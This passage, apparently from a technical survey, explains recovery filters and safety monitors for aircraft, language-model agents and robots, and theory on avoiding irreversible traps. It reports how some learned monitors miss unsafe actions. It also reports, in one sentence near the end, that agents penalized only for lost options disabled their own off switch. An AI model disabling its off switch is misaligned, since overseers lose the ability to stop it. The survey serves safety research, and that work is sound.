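where entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices, α sets how much that counts, and later steps have less weight in both totals. An agent that uses only safe actions can have an entropy of at most ln n in a state with n of them. That is 1.39 with four safe actions, 1.10 with three, and 0 with one. States beside the cliff therefore earn a smaller bonus, and so do states that tend to lead there.

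In practice, an agent doesn't know which actions are safe, so the designers subtract a penalty for failure. They prove that a large enough penalty makes the agent's most likely action safe in every viable state. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that keeps choosing actions at random, because every unsafe action keeps some small probability, so the risk of failure adds up over a long run.

The required penalty can be enormous. If it applies only when the agent fails, and failure comes long after the state has left the kernel, discounting removes most of it. A larger α also requires a larger penalty, because otherwise the bonus for randomness outweighs it.

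The proof assumes a finite system with no randomness and an exactly optimal policy, so it doesn't cover a neural network that has only approximately learned the task. It also doesn't show that the agent can withstand disturbances. The evidence for that comes from experiments in which researchers trained agents without disturbances and then added random errors to their actions. In one, a motor had to lean a pendulum towards an angle where the motor was too weak to hold it. Agents with a higher α kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood larger errors. In another, a one-legged robot hopped more slowly as α rose, and some training runs produced a robot that was hard to knock over but stood still.

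### Conditions behind the successes

Auto GCAS needs only a few variables, chiefly the aircraft's position, speed and orientation. The capture point reduces balance to a single location on the ground. With so few variables, engineers can test a filter across most of the situations where it will be used, which they can't do for the simulated walker with its 17 variables.

The method also depends on knowing the physics and the surroundings. LeClair and colleagues point out that a badly managed terrain database can undermine the whole system. If a hill is missing from the map, the projected recovery can go straight through it. Failure also has to be measurable. The computer can calculate clearance above the ground at every point on a projected path, and the monitor can use the result to check whether a recovery would succeed.

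A fallback has to be tested before a system relies on it. Fighter pilots already trained to recover with a wings-level pull-up before Auto GCAS used it, and test pilots then flew the automatic version. The pull-up also leaves the aircraft climbing away from the ground, which gives the pilot time to decide what to do next. If a fallback ended in another precarious position, the system would need a second fallback to recover from it.

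## Recovery filters for language-model agents and robots

Unlike an aircraft, a shopping site has no known equations of motion. A language-model agent also works from text, such as a web page or a written description of a road. A recovery filter for the agent therefore has to learn which states are recoverable and how to recover from them.

Two studies test this idea most directly. ReGuard, the guardrail that Pandya and colleagues built for their shopping and driving experiments, overrides an agent's action when it predicts a failure. VICS, which Nguyen and colleagues propose in the paper that introduced safe dead ends, changes which of its possible actions a robot carries out.

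### One model as monitor and fallback

ReGuard is a retrained copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. For each possible next token, it estimates the lowest margin to failure that the agent will reach if it writes that token and then acts as safely as it can. These estimates replace the likelihood scores that an ordinary language model gives to tokens. ReGuard is therefore estimating the safety value function from the toy car example, with tokens as the actions.

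The filter uses the same scores to monitor the agent and to choose a fallback. If the agent's proposed action has a positive score, the filter allows it. If not, the filter replaces it with the highest-scoring action.

ReGuard learns from a simulator that computes the margin after each physical step. Tokens in the middle of an action keep the previous margin, since nothing physical has happened yet. Most of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary would produce gibberish, so training uses only the most likely ones, which together hold 90% of the original model's probability. In the driving task, the scores also depend on reaching the goal, so ReGuard learns something closer to a capture basin than to a viability kernel. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card for driving and 150 hours for shopping.

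The simulated car moves at a constant speed and can only turn left, turn right or go straight. It has to pass two round obstacles and reach the end of a track. The table shows what happened when each system did all the steering.

| Who steers | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the car's true position and heading | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained to copy that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
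| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on another model's opinion of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came within eight points of the filter with access to the true state, using only a text description. The copying model did better than ReGuard, but its training required the right answer for every situation. When it was trained on a language model's judgments instead, its success rate fell to 44.4%. GPT-5 and GPT-4o were not trained on the task, and GPT-5 had little time to reason, so the table is weak evidence of how well a current model could steer.

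### A monitor that overrates its own driving

To test the monitor, Pandya and colleagues let proposed actions go ahead and then had ReGuard try to keep the car safe. When ReGuard succeeded, the monitor had called the action safe 99% of the time. When ReGuard failed, the monitor had given a warning only 56% of the time (its true-negative rate), so it missed 44% of the actions that led to states ReGuard couldn't recover from.

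Yet the monitor's classification of states as recoverable or not matched the true-state filter's almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Both results can hold because they concern different drivers. The monitor has learned roughly where a very good driver could still recover, but a filter must identify where its own fallback can. The monitor therefore intervenes too late in states from which an expert could recover but ReGuard can't.

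The training method may contribute to this. It values each state by the highest score available in the next state, so an overestimate in one state also inflates the scores of earlier ones. One remedy is for the filter to take over while the score is still somewhat above zero, though this causes more unnecessary takeovers.

### Why stopping looked safest

The guard that only stopped the agent was a version of Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, retrained on 200,000 examples to predict whether the next step would cause a failure. It had the lowest failure rate because it ended runs before the crash. Outside the simulation, the cars in those runs would still be moving at 10 metres per second, with no brakes.

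Pandya and colleagues then paired this classifier with the copying model from the table, which had reached the goal 81.9% of the time on its own. The success rate barely improved, because the classifier warned too late for even a good driver to avoid the obstacles. The prompts describe obstacles 20 metres across and a car that covers 5 metres per step with a turning radius of 12 metres, so even the sharpest turn moves the car only about 1 metre sideways in one step.

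ReGuard brought more cars to the goal than any of these combinations for all three Llama models it protected, without being retrained for each. This comparison is the study's best evidence for judging states by which outcomes can still be reached from them.

### Eight carts and a persuadable driver

The shopping result is much weaker. ReGuard got seven of eight starting carts (87.5%) under budget, compared with five for the model it was trained from. A difference of two carts could easily be chance, and the 95% confidence interval for ReGuard's success rate runs from 47% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o also got seven carts under budget without special training, and it removed the most expensive items first, which would leave the user better off if the removals stopped early.

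In the test of written advice to a simulated driver, training made little difference when the driver was cooperative. ReGuard got 84.9% of runs safely to the goal, compared with 82.4% for the original model. When the driver heeded only urgent advice, training raised the rate from 42.9% to 53.3%.

Pandya and colleagues also had ReGuard give advice only when the driver's intended action looked unsafe. The cooperative driver's success rate rose from 44.9% without advice to 64.2%, well below the 84.9% achieved with advice at every step. ReGuard still intervened on 62% of steps, so its advice was closer to constant than occasional.

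The method offers no formal guarantee. Pandya and colleagues suggest that statistical tests after training could bound its error rate, but they don't run any. The method also needs a simulator that reliably reports consequences. Building one is easy for a cart with ten items, but much harder for an agent that negotiates contracts or answers a company's email.

### Using a language model as the simulator

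Another language model could predict the consequences instead. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using four recent models on digital office work and simulated household tasks. In the strictest version, a model predicts the result of each proposed action, and the software sends the action back for revision if that result looks bad. The table compares agents with this check to agents without predictions.

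| Agent | Office work, safety score | Office work, completion score | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The check made office work safer for all four agents, but only Gemini completed more household tasks safely. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens in the office and 3.2 times as many in the household. When the software showed agents the prediction only as advice, the office safety score fell for two of the four.

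Some of the gains remained when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, so an agent may benefit just from having to think again, even if the forecast is wrong. The forecasts were less accurate at longer horizons, where a recovery filter needs them most. Their overall accuracy was high because most steps are safe, but they missed many of the risky ones. These results suggest that prompting a general model for predictions is a poor substitute for training a monitor on simulated outcomes. ReGuard's monitor was trained that way, so the results aren't direct evidence against it.

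### The mass of safe futures

VICS is for robots controlled by a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "fetch the houseplant" into movements. The network gives each possible action a probability, and VICS changes how an action is selected, without retraining the network.

Nguyen and colleagues first derive what an ideal choice would be. Let a be the robot's next action and ξ everything that follows, including the robot's later actions and how the world responds. With the network's policy π, a complete run has probability

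p(a, ξ) = π(a) × p(ξ | a)

Now keep only the runs that complete the task safely. To favour those with a high reward R and a low cost C, multiply the probability of each by exp(βR − λC), where β and λ set how much reward and cost matter. Reward and cost each have a part that is fixed once the robot has chosen a, and a part that depends on ξ. Adding up the runs that begin with the same action gives that action's weight:

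q(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(βR_now − λC_now) × Z(a)

Z(a) = the average, over everything that may follow a, of S × exp(βR_later − λC_later)

where S is 1 if the run completes the task safely and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the *feasible-future mass*. If β and λ are zero, Z is simply the policy's chance of completing the task safely after a, and the formula is the same Bayes' rule that gives the right proportions in constrained text generation.

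Z's *support* is whether it is above zero, meaning that some safe completion remains, and its *magnitude* is how large it is when positive. The paper's example with four possible actions shows why both matter.

| Action | Policy's probability | Next step is safe | Z | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 16/27 | No | n/a | 0 |
| Safe dead end | 8/27 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Action that usually fails later | 2/27 | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
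| Action that always succeeds | 1/27 | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |

The policy by itself favours the shortcut. A filter that checks only the next step removes the shortcut, leaving the dead end as the most likely action. A filter that checks whether each action has any chance of success also removes the dead end, but the action that usually fails is still twice as likely to be chosen as the one that always succeeds. That order reverses only when the filter also accounts for how large each action's chance of success is.

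If the network gives every action at least a tiny probability, checking for a nonzero probability rules out no actions, so the filter has to rely mostly on how large the probability is. Almost any text prefix is recoverable in principle for the same reason.

### What VICS-G calculates instead

Computing Z exactly would require going through every possible future of a cluttered room. VICS-G, the main version of VICS, uses a hand-written score:

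log π(a) + (safety of the next step) + 0.1 × z(a)

The term z stands in for the future. It gives small fixed bonuses, 0.35 for turning and 0.20 for moving forward, and subtracts points for repeating recent actions, especially one that has just failed or caused a collision. Because z has a weight of only 0.1, the larger bonus for turning changes the odds of turning relative to moving forward by just 1.5%. An action the robot has taken five times in a row keeps about 30% of its original odds. So z mainly penalizes being stuck, based on what has already happened. It may be a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't estimate the chance of finishing.

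VICS-G also intervenes rarely. It reconsiders an action only if the action repeats a failed move, ends the task too early or breaks an explicit rule. The robot carries out any other action, even one that leads to a dead end. When VICS-G does reconsider, it ranks the robot's 12 most likely actions plus the one originally chosen. Nguyen and colleagues prove a bound on how far the chosen action can fall short of the ideal one. The bound requires accurate scores, but they don't measure how accurate the scores are, and it doesn't cover actions that VICS-G doesn't reconsider.

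### Lower cost, and a rival that gives up

The test ran two versions of the robot's network, one ordinary and one trained for safety, on each of three simulated tasks. The table compares VICS-G with the unassisted network and with RCD, an earlier method that Nguyen and colleagues adapted. RCD ranks actions by their probability and the safety of the next step. Each cell shows the share of tasks completed, followed by the mean safety cost.

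| Task and network | Unassisted | VICS-G | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, ordinary | 89.4%, 1.66 | 89.4%, 1.63 | 77.5%, 0.93 |
| Pick up, safety-trained | 92.5%, 0.40 | 93.1%, 0.34 | 85.0%, 0.26 |
| Find an object, ordinary | 78.0%, 7.97 | 75.5%, 3.39 | 67.5%, 0.93 |
| Find an object, safety-trained | 85.0%, 1.12 | 85.0%, 0.86 | 81.5%, 0.26 |
| Fetch, ordinary | 48.8%, 15.05 | 51.2%, 10.78 | 30.8%, 2.97 |
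| Fetch, safety-trained | 57.0%, 3.47 | 55.8%, 3.01 | 36.6%, 1.74 |

VICS-G lowered the mean cost in all six settings, by 1.9% to 57.5%, and kept the success rate within 2.5 points of the unassisted network's. RCD had a much lower cost in every setting, but its success rate was 3.5 to 20.3 points below the unassisted network's. In one example, the robot had to find an apple. The unassisted network kept retrying a blocked move and failed at a cost of 23, RCD ended the run early at a cost of 3, and VICS-G found the apple at a cost of 11.

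RCD's formula probably explains the early endings. After a collision, the formula penalizes every movement but not the action that ends the task, so quitting becomes more attractive. VICS-G uses nearly the same penalties but normally lets the robot end the task only when the target is visible and close.

This resembles the guard that stops the car, but a robot that gives up in a living room usually does no harm, so RCD's low safety cost is a real benefit. Whether that benefit outweighs the lost tasks depends on how much each task matters. For the ordinary network on the fetch task, RCD is the better choice if a completed fetch is worth less than about 38 units of safety cost.

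### What the future term and the rollouts added

Nguyen and colleagues ran VICS-G with and without z, the part of the score meant to represent the future, and kept everything else the same. Average cost was lower with z in four of the six settings, but the 95% interval for the change in cost included zero in all six. For the ordinary network looking for an object, z reduced success by 3 points (interval 0.5 to 6) and average cost rose, although VICS-G as a whole cut costs by 57.5% in that setting. The evidence therefore supports interrupting a robot that keeps repeating a failed move, but not including z in the score.

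VICS-R follows the theory more closely. Once, early in a run, it simulates four continuations for each of up to three actions and picks the action with the most safe completions. On the fetch task with the safety-trained network, VICS-R completed 52 of 172 tasks (30.23%) at zero safety cost, compared with 48 (27.91%) for VICS-G and 49 for the unassisted network. Chance could easily produce the difference between VICS-R and VICS-G (p = 0.344).

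Four continuations are too few to compare actions reliably. Another theorem in the paper shows that about 1,050 per action would guarantee a 95% chance of choosing the best one, if there are three candidates, each has at least a 30% chance of safe completion, and the best scores twice as high as the next. The bound is conservative, so fewer would often be enough, though still many more than four. The continuations also start from a copy of the simulator's state, which a real robot wouldn't have. Even VICS-G uses safety costs and target distances supplied by the simulator.

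### Going back with a robot arm

Robots can also recover by retracing their movements. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) trained a small add-on to predict whether a robot's current attempt would fail, using the internal activations of the neural network that controls it. When the predicted risk is high, the software moves the arm back along its recent path and lets the unchanged network try again. This returns the arm to roughly where it was, but it doesn't put back any object the arm knocked over.

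On long simulated tasks, this cut the failures of three networks by 19%, 30% and 48%. Doubling the time limit alone had raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points, so the networks seldom recovered by carrying on.

Landeg and Tambe also give a simple test of whether any such intervention is worthwhile. Let S and F be the shares of runs that succeed and fail without it. If it rescues a fraction c of the failures and spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

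cF − bS

On a set of short tasks, one network succeeded 124 times for every failure. A recovery filter that rescued every failure would still lower this network's success rate if its false alarms spoiled 1% of the successes. The more reliable the original agent is, the fewer false alarms a filter can raise before it does more harm than good.

### Evidence from physical robots

No one appears to have tested ReGuard or VICS on a physical robot or independently replicated either study. The closest physical evidence comes from an earlier paper by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), the last of whom also worked on ReGuard. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* trained a monitor and fallback together, as ReGuard does, but from camera images. A robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The filter learned inside a *world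 model*, a neural network that predicts what the cameras will show next, trained on 1,300 recorded attempts.

In a simulated version with blocks that could topple, the filter's value function detected the failure at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. A classifier detected it only at step 28, when they had fallen. On the real arm, a controller that lifted the bag dangerously spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single Skittle. A careful controller spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it.

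The same filter worked with Skittles bags in other colours and with a black tablecloth, but failed with M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one M&M's bag, it intervened before the spill but didn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the filter recognised the bag but couldn't predict how it would move. They offer no formal assurance that the filter works.

Later work has begun to relax the requirement for one fixed safety rule. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter for a real robot arm sweeping a table, where the user specifies what the robot must avoid by showing it an image. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that lets the user state the rule in words. In simulation, this filter reduced violations and partly generalized to rules it hadn't seen in training.

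Researchers have also applied learned filters to robots other than fixed arms. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes obstacle avoidance on a Unitree G1, a walking humanoid. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) includes real-world trials of a different recovery method, which gives a robot's unchanged network an image of a familiar stage of the task as its goal.

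Some filters for robot arms still rely on stopping. The one in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) changes the arm's action as little as needed to avoid a collision, and triggers an emergency stop if no safe action exists. Stopping is reasonable for an arm above a table, which can usually hold still safely, but not if the arm is halfway through pouring boiling water.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter's corrections may also push a robot into situations unlike any in its training demonstrations, where the network that controls it is less reliable. The paper addresses this by training the network on more varied demonstrations, so that it can continue the task after the filter intervenes.

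## Learning which states are traps without entering them

Most of the learned filters described so far drew on simulations or recordings of machines failing. When nobody has simulated or recorded a step, an agent can test it directly only by taking it. If the step leads into a *trap*, a state whose entry causes a loss that no later policy can make up for, the agent finds out too late to avoid that loss.

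### Two identical doors

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with two identical doors. One door leads to a room where the agent gets 1 point per step forever, and the other leads to a pit where it gets nothing and can never leave. If it stays in the corridor, it gets half a point per step. The pit is behind the left door in world A and behind the right door in world B.

Until the agent opens a door, it sees the same things in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. Let l and r be the probabilities that it eventually opens the left or the right door, and w the probability that it never opens either. Compared with someone who knows the right door, its average long-run loss per step is

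World A: l + w/2

World B: r + w/2

The two losses add up to l + r + w = 1, so in at least one world the agent loses half a point or more per step. If the corridor gave a reward of 0.9 per step, the agent could limit its loss to 0.1 per step by staying there, but its total loss would still grow in proportion to time.

That total is the agent's *regret*. Theorists usually count a learner as successful if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a version of this example without the corridor to show that no algorithm can succeed in both worlds. Most earlier guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that somebody resets the agent after each attempt.

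The argument no longer applies if the agent knows something about the doors beforehand. If it has a correct model of its actions, a planning program can work out which actions are reversible without trying any. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) reports that in tests this took an average of 46 milliseconds per action for undo plans that may depend on luck, and 4.2 seconds for plans that work whatever happens. People can also supply similar knowledge by hand, by labeling software tools according to their reversibility.

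### An agent that tries everything

A less ambitious goal is to do well eventually. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current state. Even an agent at the bottom of the pit meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this modest guarantee is dangerous. The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to near-maximal reward from then on. Then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to an asymptotically optimal agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or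 "incapacitated", the paper's term for being unable to destroy itself.

The proof depends on possibilities that the agent can never rule out. Suppose it has jumped off a certain kind of ledge five times and gained nothing. In some possible world, everything up to now is the same but the sixth jump brings maximal reward forever. An agent that never jumps again would do badly in that world, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to jump a sixth time, then a seventh, and so on without end. If each jump carries at least some fixed risk of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving them all is zero.

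The theorem is about an endless life and doesn't say how soon the agent will be destroyed. "Incapacitated" is also a broad term. It would cover a robot in a padded room, which may be exactly where its owners want it. (Cohen and colleagues argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, being unable to reach any destructive state would mean a huge loss of ability.)

An agent can avoid this by accepting that it may never find the best policy. In one of the paper's examples, one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A second lever gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the second lever will never give a reward, and it values each step 10% less than the one before. Trying the second lever on the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing,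 the probability that the lever will never give a reward rises to 99%, and a further try is worth less than 0.46. It is then rational to stop, even though the lever might start giving rewards on the next step.

### Learning from an adviser

Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The adviser must never take an action that enters a trap, and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action in every state. The adviser can otherwise be quite bad at the task. The agent works as follows:

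1. It keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves. From time to time it picks one at random, according to its current beliefs, and plans as if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before acting, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps.
3. If not, it delegates the decision and updates its beliefs.
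4. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

In the corridor, the adviser would open a different door under each of the two hypotheses. The agent delegates once, sees which door the adviser chooses, and needs no more help. Dropping unlikely hypotheses lets the agent act without complete certainty, but leaves a small chance that it drops the true one and enters a trap.

Kosoy proves that regret grows more slowly than the planning horizon. If the agent looks 16 times further ahead, the bound on its total regret grows eightfold, so the bound on its average loss halves. The number of delegations roughly doubles. The proof requires a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions, and the regret bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses.

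Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, doesn't need a finite number of states. It defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and did better than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee could still enter a trap when acting alone, because the guarantee covers only its exploration.

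Help isn't always enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The agent can gradually stop asking if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. They express this second condition as

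|μ(x, advice for x) − μ(x, advice for x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

where μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in situation x and L is a constant.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. They object that in a finite world, such as Kosoy's, an agent could eventually ask about every state, whereas a real agent never sees exactly the same state twice. But their own bound on regret is weak when a situation takes many dimensions to describe. It grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n the number of dimensions. Under this bound, halving the average loss takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

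In all these schemes, the adviser already avoids the traps but doesn't have to recognise them. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may avoid a complicated and dangerous series of actions because it would never occur to them. That person couldn't warn an agent about the danger, but an agent that did only what the person does would be safe from it.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

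Without an adviser, an agent can visit only states it expects to be able to return from. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls a way of exploring δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random moment could get home with probability at least δ. Like the driver who had to stop in thick fog, the agent needs a single plan based on what it knows.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, so their method sometimes rejects safe routes.

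They tested it with a simulated rover on real terrain data from a two-square-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45° but climb slopes of up to only 5°, so it could get trapped in a crater. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps, measured as a reduction in entropy.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
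|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 98% | 7,680 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A requirement of 100% made exploration impossible. The 70% setting looks best in the table, but it allows up to a 30% chance of stranding the rover, a risk few Mars missions would accept.

The rover could identify a crater as a trap without entering it because it had a rough map from orbit, could measure heights from a distance, and had data on which slopes it could climb. It would not have detected a patch of soft sand that looked like firm ground.

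A rover also needs to check that a place is safe, as well as that it can return from it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested both requirements on a smaller area at the same Martian coordinates. A rover that checked only for a way back treated every place as reachable and explored unsafely. Another that checked only for safe ground soon reached a spot with no safe path onwards. The paper's method, which checked both, explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

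### Learning to reset

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes a way for a robot to learn which states it can return from. The robot learns one policy for doing the task and another for putting everything back afterwards. Before each step of the task policy, the software estimates how well the reset policy would do if the robot took that step. If the estimate is too low, the software cancels the step and the reset policy takes over. A person intervenes only if the reset fails.

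In simulation, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a target with half as many manual resets as usual. A robot learning to run on top of a cliff needed about a tenth of the usual number and ran better. The estimates came from 20 networks trained separately, because a single network can be badly wrong about states it has never seen. With only one network, the arm failed to learn the task.

These robots had to fall off the cliff before they learned to avoid it. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until the robot has visited it, or one like it, and needed a manual reset. The method therefore suits tasks where accidents are serious but survivable. It also treats every accident as equally bad, whether the robot pushes a block out of reach or breaks a wine glass. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a related idea, a classifier that detects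 whether the robot is in an irreversible state and should ask for help.

### Inferring traps from the order of events

An agent may also be able to learn which changes are irreversible from recordings, without having to make those changes itself. In recordings of a kitchen, a glass may be whole and then broken but never the reverse, while cupboard doors open and close in either order. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains a network on unlabelled recordings to predict which of two events came first. If its predictions are nearly always confident, the change between the events is probably irreversible. In simple synthetic tasks, agents that used these estimates learned policies that never failed.

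The order of events depends on what people chose to do as well as on what was possible. If a family always lowers the blinds in the evening and the camera runs only from noon to midnight, lowering the blinds looks as irreversible as breaking a glass. The estimate therefore measures reversibility under the recorded behaviour, not under the best policy. It also misses any trap that no one in the recordings entered. Viability kernels learned from fixed data have the same gap.

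*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for comparing only events within a fixed time window, which can miss a long route back, and for using one threshold everywhere. It proposes a running estimate based on the agent's own experience and a way to roll back bad steps. This makes the horizon easier to adjust, but an agent that relies on its own experience has to take a step to find out whether that step is reversible.

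### Penalties for lost options

Knowing that a step closes off some options doesn't settle whether to take it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent

task reward − β × d

at each step, where d measures the options it has lost and β sets how much they count. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is

d = the average over all states s of max{R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0}

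R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. Another version gives a fractional value that shrinks as the path from x to s gets longer. The baseline is a state for comparison, such as the one the agent would be in if it had done nothing.

In one test of relative reachability, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Suppose there are 100 states, and pushing the box into the corner makes 40 of them unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes only 10 unreachable. The penalties are 0.4β and 0.1β. With β = 10, the penalty for the corner is 3 points higher, so a detour that lowers the reward by 2 points is worthwhile. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can restore the baseline exactly, gives both pushes the maximum penalty. In the tests,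 agents using the cruder measure pushed the box into the corner, and agents using relative reachability didn't.

The agent's behavior also depends on the baseline. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from the belt to earn its reward, then put it back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed in that world. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment prevented both problems. But if the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so spilling coffee in the car removes no options by comparison.

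*Attainable utility preservation* penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, instead of measuring which states it can reach. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that if an agent stays able to pursue arbitrary goals, it often stays able to pursue the right one, even if its designers specified the wrong one. The method works even with randomly generated goals (*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

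The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents penalized only for losses disabled their own off switch, while those penalized for both left it alone. But penalizing gains may also lead an agent to avoid useful improvements.

These penalties help an agent weigh losses it can predict, but they don't reveal unknown traps. Krakovna and colleagues' agents practised for 10,000 episodes and could push the box into the corner any number of times. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the strength of the penalty while the agent runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This limit is useful for mistakes the agent survives but gives little protection against a single fatal one.

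### When waiting is worth the cost

One objection to this caution is that an agent that preserved every option would never do anything. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Unlike a ban on irreversible steps, a penalty for lost options lets the agent break the eggs if the reward is large enough.

Economists have a more precise answer. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a step is irreversible and better information is on its way, keeping the choice open has a value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. Suppose a step pays 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting now is worth

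0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

If the agent can wait and learn the truth at a cost of 1, it will act only if the step turns out to be good. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6

Waiting would be worth 7 if it carried no penalty. It stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 3, which is the expected loss the agent avoids by waiting (0.3 × 10).

An agent can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop waiting. If the step is 95% likely to be good, learning the truth is worth only 0.5, so an agent that would have to give up 1 to learn it should act at once. Information is also worth less when it is less reliable. In the original example, a test that is right 80% of the time raises the expected value from 4 to 5, so it is worth at most 1. A cook already knows what breaking an egg does, and so gains nothing by waiting.

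Waiting can itself close an option. If the opportunity has a 50% chance of disappearing in the meantime, waiting is worth at most 3.5 even if it has no other downside, and acting now is better. If the agent could undo a bad step without any loss, it could act, see what happened, and get the full 7.

In the corridor with two identical doors, the agent gains nothing just by waiting, because it learns nothing new. Waiting is worthwhile if the agent can use the time to ask someone who knows which door is safe.
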